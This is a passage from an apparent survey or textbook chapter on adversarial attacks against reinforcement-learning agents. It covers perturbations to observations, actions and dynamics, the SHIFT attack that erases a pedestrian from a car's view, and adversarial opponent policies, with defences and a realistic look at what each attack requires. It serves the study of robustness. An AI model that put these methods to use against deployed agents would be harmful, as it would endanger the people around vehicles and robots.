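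If a linear model has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, FGSM shifts its output by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks that consist of many linear pieces. An image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and moving in the FGSM direction crossed between pieces more often than moving in a random direction. The pixel example therefore correctly explains why the number of inputs matters, but for a real network one straight step only roughly approximates the best attack.

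The natural remedy is to take several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recompute the gradient after each:

$$x_{k+1} = x + \operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(x_k + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y)\big) - x\Big)$$

The clipping limits each pixel's total change to $\epsilon$. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits the iterated form to Kurakin and colleagues in 2016. Papers on agents usually call this form projected gradient descent (PGD).

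### The first attacks on Atari agents

Huang and colleagues were the first to attack a trained agent in this way. They used DQN, A3C (an actor-critic method) and TRPO to train agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). A3C and TRPO train policies that give a probability for each action. For each pairing of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting points, kept at most three of the best, and averaged the return over ten games.

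Every combination was vulnerable. In many cases, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.001$ cut the return by half or more. This $\epsilon$ is about the size one would expect from the pixel example. Atari agents take four images at once, so they have 28,224 inputs, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.00106.

Such a change is only a quarter of one grey level. Huang and colleagues note that rounding removes it when the altered image is converted to ordinary 8-bit pixels, which leaves the image identical to the original. The result is striking as a fact about networks, but the threat is limited because an adversary can't show such an image on a screen or put it in front of a camera. The adversary has to change the numbers inside the agent's software after the conversion.

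They also tried limiting the total change across all pixels (the $L_1$ norm) instead of the largest change to any one pixel. For the same $\epsilon$, these perturbations did the most damage, by altering a few pixels drastically. In Pong, the best such perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. A person would notice the fake ball, but the attack no longer depends on changes smaller than one grey level.

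In their transfer tests, the adversary had no access to the victim's network and computed the perturbations on another policy trained for the same game. The attack was weaker than with direct access, and weaker still when the other policy had been trained with a different algorithm from the victim's. Even then, it lowered the return significantly in most games, and with the $L_1$ limit it worked nearly as well as direct access for most combinations of game and algorithm.

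DQN agents seemed more fragile than the other two, but this comparison is less certain than the main result because some combinations had only one policy good enough to test. If anything, the main result understates the danger, because Huang and colleagues chose FGSM for its speed and accepted a lower success rate. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) also found that very small perturbations easily fool these policies.

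### One perturbation for every frame

An adversary that computes a new perturbation at every step has to keep up with the agent. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) measured how hard this is. Atari games show 60 frames a second, which leaves an attack about 16 milliseconds per frame. FGSM is fast enough, since it needs only one or two milliseconds. But the agent's input consists of the last four frames, and FGSM computes changes to all four after the last one arrives. The adversary would therefore have to rewrite the three frames already stored in the agent's memory.

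They avoided both problems with a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern computed in advance and added to whatever the agent sees. Their adversary has a copy of the victim's network. It records one episode and keeps only the critical moments, where the network's action values differ more than average. It adjusts the pattern until adding it changes the chosen action in 95% of these moments or a set number of rounds has passed. For a DQN playing Pong, preparation took from about half a minute to a little over two minutes. During the game, adding the pattern took 0.027 milliseconds per frame.

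With $\epsilon = 0.01$, or about two and a half grey levels, a DQN that normally won Pong 21–0 lost by the same margin. In Freeway, the score fell from 34 to 2.1. This version of the attack added a different pattern to each of the four frames. A simpler version that added the same pattern to all four was almost as effective, reducing the scores to −19.8 in Pong and 4.0 in Freeway. Random noise of the same size caused no significant drop, as expected from the pixel example.

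*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) tested whether one pattern can work on many different screens by computing a harmful direction from one random state and comparing its effect with that of a random direction in other states and other games. Korkmaz (2023) reports in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* that harmful directions are shared across states, games and training algorithms. An adversary can therefore prepare much of its attack before it sees the state it will exploit.

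The effect of any such attack depends heavily on $\epsilon$. Tekgul and colleagues also attacked a Pong agent that Zhang and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations. The agent still won every point at $\epsilon = 0.01$ but lost nearly every point at $\epsilon = 0.02$.

### Patches and painted objects

A universal perturbation still covers the whole image, so the adversary must alter the image between the camera and the policy. A patch covers only a small region but may change it completely, and an adversary could print it and place it in view of the camera. By analogy with printed attacks on classifiers, Huang and colleagues suggested that an attacker might paint a road surface in chosen places to confuse a car's lane-following policy, but they didn't test this.

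*Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) tested an adversary that changes only a fraction of the pixels and only at some moments. It cannot see inside the network, so it queries the policy to search for a change that alters the action probabilities. This adversary still edits the input directly and can choose new pixels each time. A patch on a lamp post is fixed in place, so it has to work on a passing car from many distances and angles and in changing light. The adversary can't switch the patch off between useful moments, but doesn't need any access to the car.

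A patch is part of the world, so it does not quite fit a model in which the true state stays unchanged. A reasonable test is whether removing the object would change the journey if the car took the same sequence of actions. Removing paint that looks like a lane marking would make no difference, so the paint counts as an attack on the observation. A concrete block would affect the journey, so putting one on the road changes the dynamics.

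### Rotation, blur and brightness

Korkmaz objects that gradient attacks assume a very powerful adversary who has access to the victim's perception system, knows how it was trained and can alter its observations in real time. In the 2023 paper, Korkmaz instead studies changes that need no information about the policy: rotating the image by a few degrees, shifting it by a pixel or two, blurring it, changing its brightness and contrast, tilting the perspective, and adding compression artefacts.

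To compare results across games, Korkmaz divides the drop in the agent's score by the largest drop the game allows. The result, called the impact, is 0 if the agent does as well as it does without the attack and 1 if it gets the lowest possible score. The baseline is an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which uses the agent's network to search for the smallest change to the observation that alters the top action.

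| Game | Carlini–Wagner attack | Rotation | Shift | Brightness and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.98 | 1.00 (1.4°) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| James Bond | 0.45 | 0.64 (1.6°) | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.99 (3°) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| River Raid | 0.93 | 0.94 (1.8°) | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Time Pilot | 0.57 | 0.58 (5°) | 0.62 | 0.66 |

In James Bond, shifting the image by one pixel did nearly twice as much harm as the attack that used the network. The differences in Time Pilot are well within the margin of error. Measured by the usual norms, most of these changes are far too large for the set $B(s)$ that most defences assume.

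Agents trained to resist small perturbations did no better against changes such as brightness and blurring, and Korkmaz concludes that they are often less robust than ordinary agents. One range of brightness changes barely affected the ordinary agent but made the specially trained one's performance collapse completely. Gradient attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, while brightness changes affect its coarse structure, and Korkmaz suggests that training against one kind leaves the agent exposed to the other. There are exceptions, such as Bank Heist, where blurring ruined the ordinary agent's performance (an impact of 0.98) but had almost no effect on one of the two specially trained agents (0.003).

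A natural change requires less of an adversary than any of the other attacks here. Tilting a camera mount by two degrees is enough, and a loose screw could cause the same tilt by accident. But the adversary needs a setting that works. Korkmaz used different settings for each game, with rotations from 1.4 to 5 degrees, and an adversary who couldn't experiment would have to guess.

More recent defences cope well with these changes. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests several of the changes on an agent protected by a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The defence uses the model to reconstruct what the agent should be seeing from its earlier observations. A one-degree rotation cut an unprotected Pong agent's score from 21 to −20, while the protected agent still scored 14.6.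 With the diffusion model retrained on rotated and shifted images, the agent scored 20 even under a three-degree rotation. Sun and colleagues point out that rotating the picture doesn't change where the ball is relative to the paddles, so the reconstruction can recover everything the agent needs.

### Sensor readings and the whole action distribution

Many agents receive a list of measurements instead of an image. Zhang and colleagues attacked simulated robots whose inputs describe their own bodies, with 17 numbers for a two-legged walker and 376 for a humanoid. An adversary can combine far fewer small changes across 17 inputs than across thousands of pixels, but at $\epsilon = 0.05$, measured on rescaled inputs, the walker's return still fell from 4,620 to 914. Having thousands of inputs makes an attack easier but isn't necessary, at least if the adversary can make larger changes.

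Choosing what to maximise is also harder when attacking robots. Their actions are continuous, such as a force at each joint, so there is no second-best action to promote over the best one. Searching for a false state that the critic rates as bad did not reduce the humanoid's return, which was 5,495 under attack and 5,271 without one. The critic estimates how good it would be to be in the false state, but the adversary needs to know how bad the resulting action would be in the true state. Tekgul and colleagues met the same problem when they used the critic to build universal perturbations for robots, and needed an $\epsilon$ of about 0.2 to fool the policy effectively.

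Zhang and colleagues did much better with their maximal action difference attack. It searches for the false state that moves the distribution over actions furthest from the original, without using the critic. The attack reduced the humanoid's return to 1,140.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, start from a similar idea. They object to attacks that draw one action from the policy before the perturbation and one after it, and then push the two apart. Any single draw is partly luck, and if the attack makes one action unlikely, the agent can often choose a neighbouring one that works just as well. Their attack uses PGD to maximise the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap:

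$$J = -\ln \int_A \sqrt{\pi(a \mid x')\,\pi(a \mid x)}\; da$$

Suppose a car's steering angle normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and a perturbation triples the standard deviation without moving the mean. Comparing the means would show no change, but the distance rises from 0 to about 0.26, and the car swerves far more often. If the spread is the same for every observation, as Zhang and colleagues assume for their robots, the new measure is a quarter of the one they maximised in 2020, and both attacks search for the same perturbation. The advance is therefore smaller than it appears, and matters mainly for policies whose spread varies with the observation.

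The tests used a simulated racing car with lidar, an accelerometer, a speedometer, a gyroscope and a magnetometer, and set $\epsilon = 0.1$. The attack lowered the average reward from 26.0 to 20.0 when the car had to reach a goal, from 42.1 to 33.4 when it had to drive in circles, and from 9.1 to 5.4 when it had to press buttons. According to Duan and colleagues, these drops are on average 18.67% larger than those from the best rival attack. Most of that average advantage comes from the button task, where it was about 45%, compared with roughly 5% and 7% in the other two.

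The norm bound is also a poor guide to which attacks are feasible with such sensors. It lets the adversary alter every reading independently, so the speedometer might show the car slowing while the accelerometer shows it speeding up. An adversary attacking a real car would have to control five instruments at once, and even a simple consistency check could limit what it can do with them.

### Perturbations that change the meaning of a scene

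Sun and colleagues argue that recent defences look strong mainly because the usual attacks don't change the content of the scene. If an attack adds grainy noise to an image of a street, the pedestrian is still there, and a diffusion model can recover her by removing the noise. They aim to change the content instead. In their definition, an image is valid if the agent could reach a state that looks like it, and a perturbation changes the meaning if the valid image nearest to the perturbed one isn't the true one. Replacing the view of the pedestrian with a clean picture of the empty crossing therefore changes the meaning, but adding noise doesn't, because the noisy image is still closest to the true view.

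The SHIFT attack also uses a diffusion model, which the adversary trains on unattacked play to generate the next frame from recent frames and actions. Without guidance, the model generates an image close to the true frame. During the attack, a gradient from the victim's Q-function steers generation towards images that make the victim choose an action with low value in the true state. A second network, trained to recognise normal frames, keeps the images realistic.

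SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and edits it, for instance by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. SHIFT-I continues from the false frames the victim has already seen and builds an imaginary journey in which the car has already passed the crossing. In both cases the car drives on and hits the pedestrian. The imaginary journey is consistent from frame to frame, but a single true frame would expose it.

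In Freeway, Sun and colleagues attacked an agent that uses a diffusion model as a defence. The agent scored about 29 under norm-bounded attacks with $\epsilon = 15/255$, 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. In a city driving simulator, an undefended agent scored 40.3 without an attack, while an agent with another diffusion-based defence scored 6.2 under SHIFT-I. Sun and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack breaks existing defences, including the most sophisticated. They tested five defences and left out two that would have taken too much computation to train on images.

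The paper also reports results for attacks on only a quarter of the steps, but SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I treat the remaining steps differently. SHIFT-O shows the agent the true frame on those steps. In the shooting game Doom, this made it almost harmless to one defended agent, which scored 65.4, compared with 75.4 for an undefended agent that isn't attacked. SHIFT-I still did severe damage in the same test, with a score of −256. However, between the attacked steps it keeps feeding the agent imaginary frames and only stops steering them towards bad actions, so the agent never sees the real game.

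A 2017 attack on Pong had already changed the meaning of the picture, but only because its perturbation happened to look like a ball. SHIFT is designed to produce believable scenes.

### What each form demands of an adversary

These attacks differ at least as much in the access they require as in the harm they do:

| Form | What the adversary must be able to alter | What it needs to know or have | Work at each step |
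|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD | The whole current input, including stored frames | The victim's network or a similar one | 1–2 ms for FGSM, about 20 ms for ten steps of PGD |
| Universal perturbation | Each new frame as it arrives | The victim's network and one recorded episode | 0.027 ms |
| Patch or painted object | One spot in the scene | A design that works from many viewpoints | None |
| Rotation, blur, brightness | The camera or its settings | A setting that works | Almost none |
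| Attack on the action distribution | All sensor readings at once | The victim's action probabilities and their gradient | 50–100 gradient steps |
| SHIFT | The entire image | The policy, its Q-function, the true state and a copy of the environment for training | About 200 ms |

The timings come from different computers, so they are only a rough guide. Sun and colleagues consider 200 milliseconds fast enough for real-time use, but it would be too slow for a car that makes ten decisions a second.

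Tekgul and colleagues point out that an adversary who can rewrite the agent's memory doesn't need a carefully computed perturbation, because it could write anything there. A similar point applies to SHIFT. An adversary who can replace a car's entire camera feed as it drives, and who knows the true state and the policy, could already do a lot of damage with cruder methods, such as replaying an old recording of an empty road. SHIFT adds a false scene that fits what the agent has just seen, which matters only if someone or something is checking the feed.

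## Attacks on the agent's actions and on the environment's dynamics

Suppose a self-driving car on a motorway is catching up with a lorry and correctly decides to move into a gap in the left lane. An observation attack could harm the car only by changing that decision. An adversary who controls the steering motor or the road surface can leave the decision unchanged and alter its result. If the wheels turn further than the policy's action specified, the car hits the central barrier even though the policy received the true state and selected the right action.

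In the state-adversarial MDP of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary appears only inside the policy. An action attack moves it into the transition. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the action that takes effect when the policy chooses $a$ in state $s$. The value of a state under attack is then

$$\tilde V(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \mu(s,a))\,\big[R(s,\mu(s,a),s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

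A dynamics attack leaves the action $a$ unchanged but replaces the transition function $T$. In both action and dynamics attacks, the policy receives the true state, so making the network insensitive to false observations doesn't help. Even an optimal policy can fail, so a successful attack isn't by itself evidence of a flaw in the network.

### Two models of an unreliable action

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two versions of the MDP in which an adversary with its own policy $\bar\pi$ interferes with the agent's actions. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's power. In the probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), the adversary takes over completely with probability $\alpha$ at each step:

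$$\pi^{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(a \mid s)$$

In the noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), the adversary always interferes, but only partly. If the agent chooses $a$ and the adversary chooses $\bar a$, the environment receives

$$a' = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a$$

In both models, the value of the agent's policy is its expected return against the worst possible $\bar\pi$.

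Suppose steering commands run from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). The agent chooses −0.2 to change lanes, the adversary chooses 1, and $\alpha = 0.1$. In the PR-MDP, the car executes the agent's command with probability 0.9 and steers full right with probability 0.1. In the NR-MDP, it always executes −0.08, so it changes lanes too slowly.

A probability of 0.1 may sound small, but if the car makes ten decisions a second, the chance that the adversary replaces at least one of them within five seconds is

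$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

The attack replaces an average of five commands in each five-second period. The harm depends on how quickly the car recovers from each wrong command. Each lasts a tenth of a second, and three in a row occur in only about 4% of periods.

Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic model to a sudden push and the noisy one to a constant force. For example, a robot that is heavier than expected behaves as if someone were pushing against its movements. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) uses the probabilistic model with a takeover probability of at most $\rho$. It relates this model to limits on the total variation distance, because replacing actions with probability $\rho$ changes the action distribution by at most $\rho$ in that distance.

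A PR-MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but in some NR-MDPs the agent does better by acting at random. Suppose a crate falls off the lorry straight ahead, and the reward is the distance by which the car misses it, which equals the size of the steering action that takes effect. If the car always steers fully left and $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary can reduce the distance to 0.8 by steering fully right. If the car instead tosses a coin to choose between full left and full right, and the adversary must choose its action without knowing the result, the adversary increases the distance as often as it reduces it, and the average is 0.9. Acting at random doesn't help in a PR-MDP, because the agent's choice has no effect when the adversary is in control.

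The coin helps only if the adversary can't see the command. A gust of wind doesn't depend on the command, but someone who has tampered with the cable to the steering motor can read the command before changing it, which returns the distance to 0.8.

Both definitions contain a worst-case adversary, but the experiments tested milder disturbances. Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots against a learned adversary, then evaluated them with randomly replaced actions and with body masses not used in training. In most environments, these robots did better than ordinarily trained ones, even without disturbances. The results are good evidence of robustness to accidents, but weaker evidence of robustness to an adversary who looks for the worst action.

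### Myopic and look-ahead attacks

An adversary can follow a gradient to find a harmful action, much as it does to find a harmful image. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues developed two such attacks in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019). Both assume an adversary that can alter the victim's actions, has a copy of its network, and can run its training environment.

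The myopic action-space (MAS) attack treats each step separately. It looks for the perturbation $\delta_t$, of size at most $b$, that most reduces the rewards from now on, assuming that it won't attack again. The victim's Q-function stands in for those rewards, so the adversary moves the action in the direction that lowers the Q-value and then shrinks the change to fit the budget:

$$\delta_t = P_b\big(-\eta\,\nabla_a Q(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

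Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $P_b$ replaces a perturbation that is too large with the nearest one of size $b$. Suppose the unrestricted perturbation is 1.5 in steering and 2 in acceleration, and $b = 0.5$. With the $L_2$ norm, the adversary changes steering by 0.3 and acceleration by 0.4. With the $L_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes, it changes only acceleration, by 0.5.

The gradient step fails if the victim chooses the exact peak of a smooth Q-function, because the gradient there is zero and gives no direction. For agents based on Q-values, Lee and colleagues instead estimated a gradient numerically from random actions. For agents trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method, they used the probability of each action in place of its Q-value. This pushes the victim towards actions it rarely takes, on the assumption that these are bad. They also prove that the method converges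 if the errors of such substitutes are independent from step to step, which they admit is hard to verify.

The look-ahead action-space (LAS) attack has a total budget $B$ for a window of $H$ steps and can divide it unevenly:

1. The adversary simulates the next $H$ steps with its copies of the victim and the environment.
2. It computes an unrestricted perturbation for each simulated step.
3. It reduces the sizes of these perturbations until together they fit within $B$.
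4. It applies only the first one to the real victim, deducts its size from $B$, shortens the window by a step and plans again.

Suppose the car will be alongside the lorry in the third and fourth of the next five steps, and the unrestricted perturbations have sizes 0.5, 0.5, 4, 3 and 0.5. With $B = 5$ and the $L_1$ norm over time, the adversary subtracts 1 from each size and sets negative results to zero, which leaves 0, 0, 3, 2 and 0. It therefore uses its whole budget in the two steps when the car is next to the lorry. A myopic adversary with the same total budget has $b = B/H = 1$, so it can change each action by at most 1.

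The simulation uses the victim's normal actions, without the planned perturbations, so the adversary can predict when an attack would matter but not where its attacks will take the car. Replanning at every step partly compensates for this.

Lee and colleagues tested the attacks mainly on a PPO agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, running ten episodes per setting. With $B = 3$ and $H = 5$, only the look-ahead attack lowered the reward. With $B = 5$, the myopic attack had a visible effect and the look-ahead attack had a severe one. Spreading the same budget over ten steps generally made the attacks weaker. The look-ahead attack's advantage shrank at high budgets because both attacks were close to the maximum damage they could do. On a two-legged walker, whose four joint commands depend closely on one another, the myopic attack also sometimes worked well.

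These perturbations were large relative to the spacecraft's two engine commands, which each run from −1 to 1. A myopic adversary with $b = 1$ can shift one command by half its range, and a look-ahead adversary can shift it further at the steps it chooses. Comparing the attacks at equal total budgets is fair if the adversary is limited by energy. But if the victim's operators would notice any single large deviation, the limit per step matters more, and the look-ahead attack loses much of its advantage.

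An additive perturbation only makes sense for continuous actions, because a discrete action such as "change lanes" is not a quantity. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) presents a different method that also covers discrete actions. A second network is trained to add perturbations to the victim's Q-values, which changes the action the victim selects. The attack lowered rewards in Atari games, a driving simulator and robot control, and was more effective with a larger perturbation bound. But the adversary needs access to the victim's software between the network's output and the choice of action, whereas the attacks of Lee and colleagues could in principle happen at the motor.

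### Four points at which to change the outcome

Changing the action is one of four ways to alter what happens next. In the scheme of Schott and colleagues, the other three change the state before the transition, the transition rule, and the state after the transition. The lane change looks different in each case:

| What the adversary changes | How the next state arises | In the lane change |
|---|---|---|
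| Action | $s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a'_t)$ | The wheels turn further than the policy ordered |
| State before the transition | $s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid \tilde s_t, a_t)$ | After the car decides to move over, a van jumps forward into the gap |
| Transition rule | $s_{t+1} \sim \tilde T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$ | The road has less grip, or the van speeds up as the car moves over |
| State after the transition | $\tilde s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$, which the adversary then changes to $s_{t+1}$ | The car moves over normally, then the van jumps to a spot just ahead of it |

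The second and fourth cases both move the van, but the car can still react only in the fourth. A real van can't change position instantly, so both cases belong mostly to simulators. On a real road, the van has to accelerate into the gap, so its movement is part of the transition. If the van's driver does this deliberately and uses only legal moves, the driver is an adversarial opponent.

From the victim's side, all four change how the world responds to its actions. Tessler and colleagues show that the PR-MDP is equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose transition probabilities are a mixture of the normal ones and those that the adversary's actions would produce. But attacks on actions can't reproduce every change to the environment. For example, no change to the car's steering can put a van in the gap. Schott and colleagues accordingly note that action attacks offer less variety. They are easier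 to carry out, however, because the other kinds need what the survey calls levers in the environment, such as a way to set the van's position or speed.

Some attacks use the victim's network to decide how to move these levers. In one that Schott and colleagues describe, the adversary computes which change to the observation would most reduce the critic's estimate of the state's value. It then makes the same change in the environment, so that the observation is true. The critic is more useful here than in observation attacks, where it rates a state that the victim isn't in. In a variant, the adversary looks for the change that most alters the victim's decision. This is usually less effective in the long run, because it tends to make the victim switch back and forth, for example between left and right, without affecting where it ends up. Both attacks need a lever for each part of the observation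 that the adversary wants to change.

### Searching for a bad road

An adversary may also set the dynamics once, in advance, and let the victim fail without further interference. Xiao and colleagues searched for such settings. The adversary picks a target state, such as the car being off the road and against an obstacle, and looks for dynamics $\mathcal{M}'$ under which the victim's normal policy leads there by step $t$:

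$$\mathcal{M}' = \arg\min_{\mathcal{M}} \big\lVert s'_t - \mathbb{E}[s_t \mid \pi, \mathcal{M}] \big\rVert$$

Here $s'_t$ is the target, and $s_t$ is the state the victim reaches. The adversary is itself a reinforcement learning agent. It proposes changes to the parameters, runs the victim in the changed environment, and gets a reward of 1 divided by the remaining distance to the target. It doesn't need access to the internals of the victim's network.

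In the driving simulator, the adversary could change ten numbers describing the road's friction and the size of its bumps. For two simulated robots it could change the masses of the body parts and their inertia, which is their resistance to rotation. No parameter could change by more than 10%. Xiao and colleagues compared the search with randomly chosen dynamics under the same limit:

| Victim | Final distance to target, random search | Final distance to target, learned search |
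|---|---|---|
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 7.91 | 5.76 |
| One-legged robot (Hopper) | 1.89 | 0.0017 |
| Car (TORCS) | 25.02 | 22.75 |

Xiao and colleagues call the learned search very effective, but their results support that only for the one-legged robot, which ended up almost exactly in the target state. Compared with random search, the distance to the target state was 27% shorter for the running robot and only 9% shorter for the car. These distances also don't measure how bad the outcome was. A car that ended up far from its target state might have crashed somewhere else or driven on safely.

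### Pushing a walking robot

Four-legged robots are a harder test, because their developers already train them with random pushes, slippery ground and sensor noise. Shi, Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary to make such robots fall (*Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, 2024). In their simplest experiment, a simulated ANYmal robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second while the adversary pushed its body horizontally, with up to 100 newtons along each of two axes. This force would accelerate a robot of about 50 kilograms by at most 2 metres per second squared along each axis, about a fifth of gravity. The adversary could choose a new force as often as the robot chose a new action.

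Shi and colleagues first trained an adversary that could push the robot sideways in only one direction, and it learned to topple the robot. Retraining the robot's controller against this adversary protected the robot from that pattern of pushes. They then trained a new adversary that could push in both directions. It also toppled the robot, and it tended to push in the direction that the retraining hadn't covered.

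Shi and colleagues penalized the adversary for every step on which the robot hadn't failed, and gave it smaller rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it and forcing its joints beyond their torque limits. The usual objective is to lower the victim's reward, but an adversary could lower a walking robot's reward considerably by slowing it down, because the robot earns much of that reward for keeping to the commanded speed.

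Shi and colleagues also had to stop the adversary from behaving unrealistically. Ordinary training produced forces that flipped between extremes, which real disturbances rarely do. A penalty on the weights of the adversary's network made its output change more smoothly, and the attack still worked. The researchers could control the forces only in simulation, so they left them out of the tests on the real robot. The falls from pushing are therefore simulated results, although the researchers chose the limits from experience with robots in the field.

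### Which of these attacks could happen

Xiao and colleagues suggest that an adversary could alter actions through malicious hardware in an actuator or a weakness in the wireless link that carries its commands. Schott and colleagues consider tampering with actuator commands a realistic threat in industrial control systems. But someone who fully controls a car's steering can crash it no matter how good its policy is, so an action attack tests the policy only if the adversary's power is limited. The limit might come from a safety mechanism that rejects large deviations, or from the energy needed to influence a motor. Lee and colleagues mention both energy and detection as reasons for a budget, but leave what a victim could detect to later work.

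Xiao and colleagues consider the dynamics attack the most realistic of the three because it needs no access to the victim's electronics. Of the twelve attacks they list, it is the only one they mark as physically feasible. Pouring oil on a road or attaching a weight to a robot is easier than rewriting the victim's camera images, but it is much harder to set ten road parameters to the exact values found by a search. The adversary also needs a simulator accurate enough for the result to carry over to the real road. A weight on a robot changes several masses and inertias together, whereas the search treats them as separate numbers.

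Both kinds of perturbation also occur without an adversary. Tyre pressure, vehicle mass and road conditions vary, as Tessler and colleagues point out, and motors wear out. Developers can use a learned adversary to find the worst cases within that normal range, provided they specify the range correctly. Shi and colleagues object to an earlier attack on the joint torques of a simulated robot because such extreme failures are uncommon in practice.

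### Regret as an alternative to the final reward

The victim's total reward can be misleading when the adversary controls the action. In one episode of the spacecraft experiment, the craft landed, then the attack made it lift off again and hover until time ran out. It didn't crash, but it lost reward by burning fuel, and a crash could also have produced a low score.

Standen and colleagues propose measuring regret instead. One way to make this precise uses $V^*(s)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$, the highest values achievable without an attack. If $a'_t$ is the action that takes effect and the dynamics are otherwise normal, the loss relative to the best policy is exactly the sum of the regrets at each step:

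$$V^*(s_0) - \mathbb{E}[G_0] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a'_t)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the best possible undiscounted return on the motorway is 100, and two cars each score 40 after the adversary changes one steering command. The first car goes straight into the lorry. Its regret is 60 at the attacked step and zero afterwards, because no later action could help. The second car ends up straddling the lane marking, from which it could still score 95, so its regret at the attacked step is only 5. Its policy has rarely been in that position and overcorrects, which adds 55 more. The first car needs a mechanical limit on sudden steering, while the second needs more training in unusual positions.

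A dynamics attack also changes the best possible return, so the victim's return should be compared with the best return possible under the changed dynamics. If an oily road lowers the best possible return from 100 to 80 and the victim scores 50, no policy could have avoided losing the first 20 points, and the other 30 are lost because of the victim's policy.

Standen and colleagues did not test their proposal, and computing regret is difficult because nobody knows $Q^*$ for a realistic driving task. The victim's critic is a poor substitute, since an attack may lead to states on which the critic has had as little training as the policy. In a simulator, researchers could restore the state after the attack and try many continuations, which is slow but doesn't rely on the critic. They would also have to decide whether the adversary can attack again. If it can, the best response may be to slow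 down and keep well away from the lorry, and a measure that assumes no further attacks would count that caution as a mistake.

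## Attacks through opponents, teammates and messages

A driver who wants to disrupt a self-driving car's lane change can speed up and close the gap, as drivers often do. If the car then fails, it is because its policy responds badly to another driver's legal move.

### A game with one frozen player

A Markov decision process has only one decision-maker, so it has no place for the other driver. A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, lets several players act at once. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, write the version with an adversary $\alpha$ and a victim $\nu$ as

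$$M = \big(S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu)\big)$$

Each player has its own actions and its own reward function, and the next state depends on both actions through $T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss, so that $R_\alpha = -R_\nu$. At the other extreme, all members of a cooperative team receive the same reward.

Games are usually harder to solve than MDPs because each player's best policy depends on the other's. At execution time this difficulty disappears. The victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ no longer changes, so the adversary can treat the victim as part of the environment:

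$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

This leaves an ordinary one-player MDP, which is a special case of the meta-MDP of McMahan and colleagues. The adversary doesn't need to know $T_\alpha$, because it can learn by playing against the victim many times. If the victim has a memory, the memory's contents are also part of the state, and the adversary usually can't see them.

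Rock-paper-scissors shows how an adversary can exploit a victim whose policy is fixed. Suppose the victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An adversary that always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. Against perfect play it would gain nothing on average. The difference, 0.25, is the victim's exploitability. Nobody can compute this number for a game as large as Go, but the average gain of any adversary that beats the victim is a lower bound on it.

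### Robots that win by falling over

Gleave and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots that play simple sports. Another group had trained the victims by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps and received a reward only at the end of each game. They could observe the victims' actions but could not see inside the victims' networks.

In "You Shall Not Pass", a humanoid runner tries to reach a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. A normally trained blocker won 47% of games, while an adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

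To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing the opponent's position in its input with a fixed, typical value:

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | At most 1% |

Blinding the runner made it worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary's body therefore works much like an observation perturbation, except that the runner's observations are accurate.

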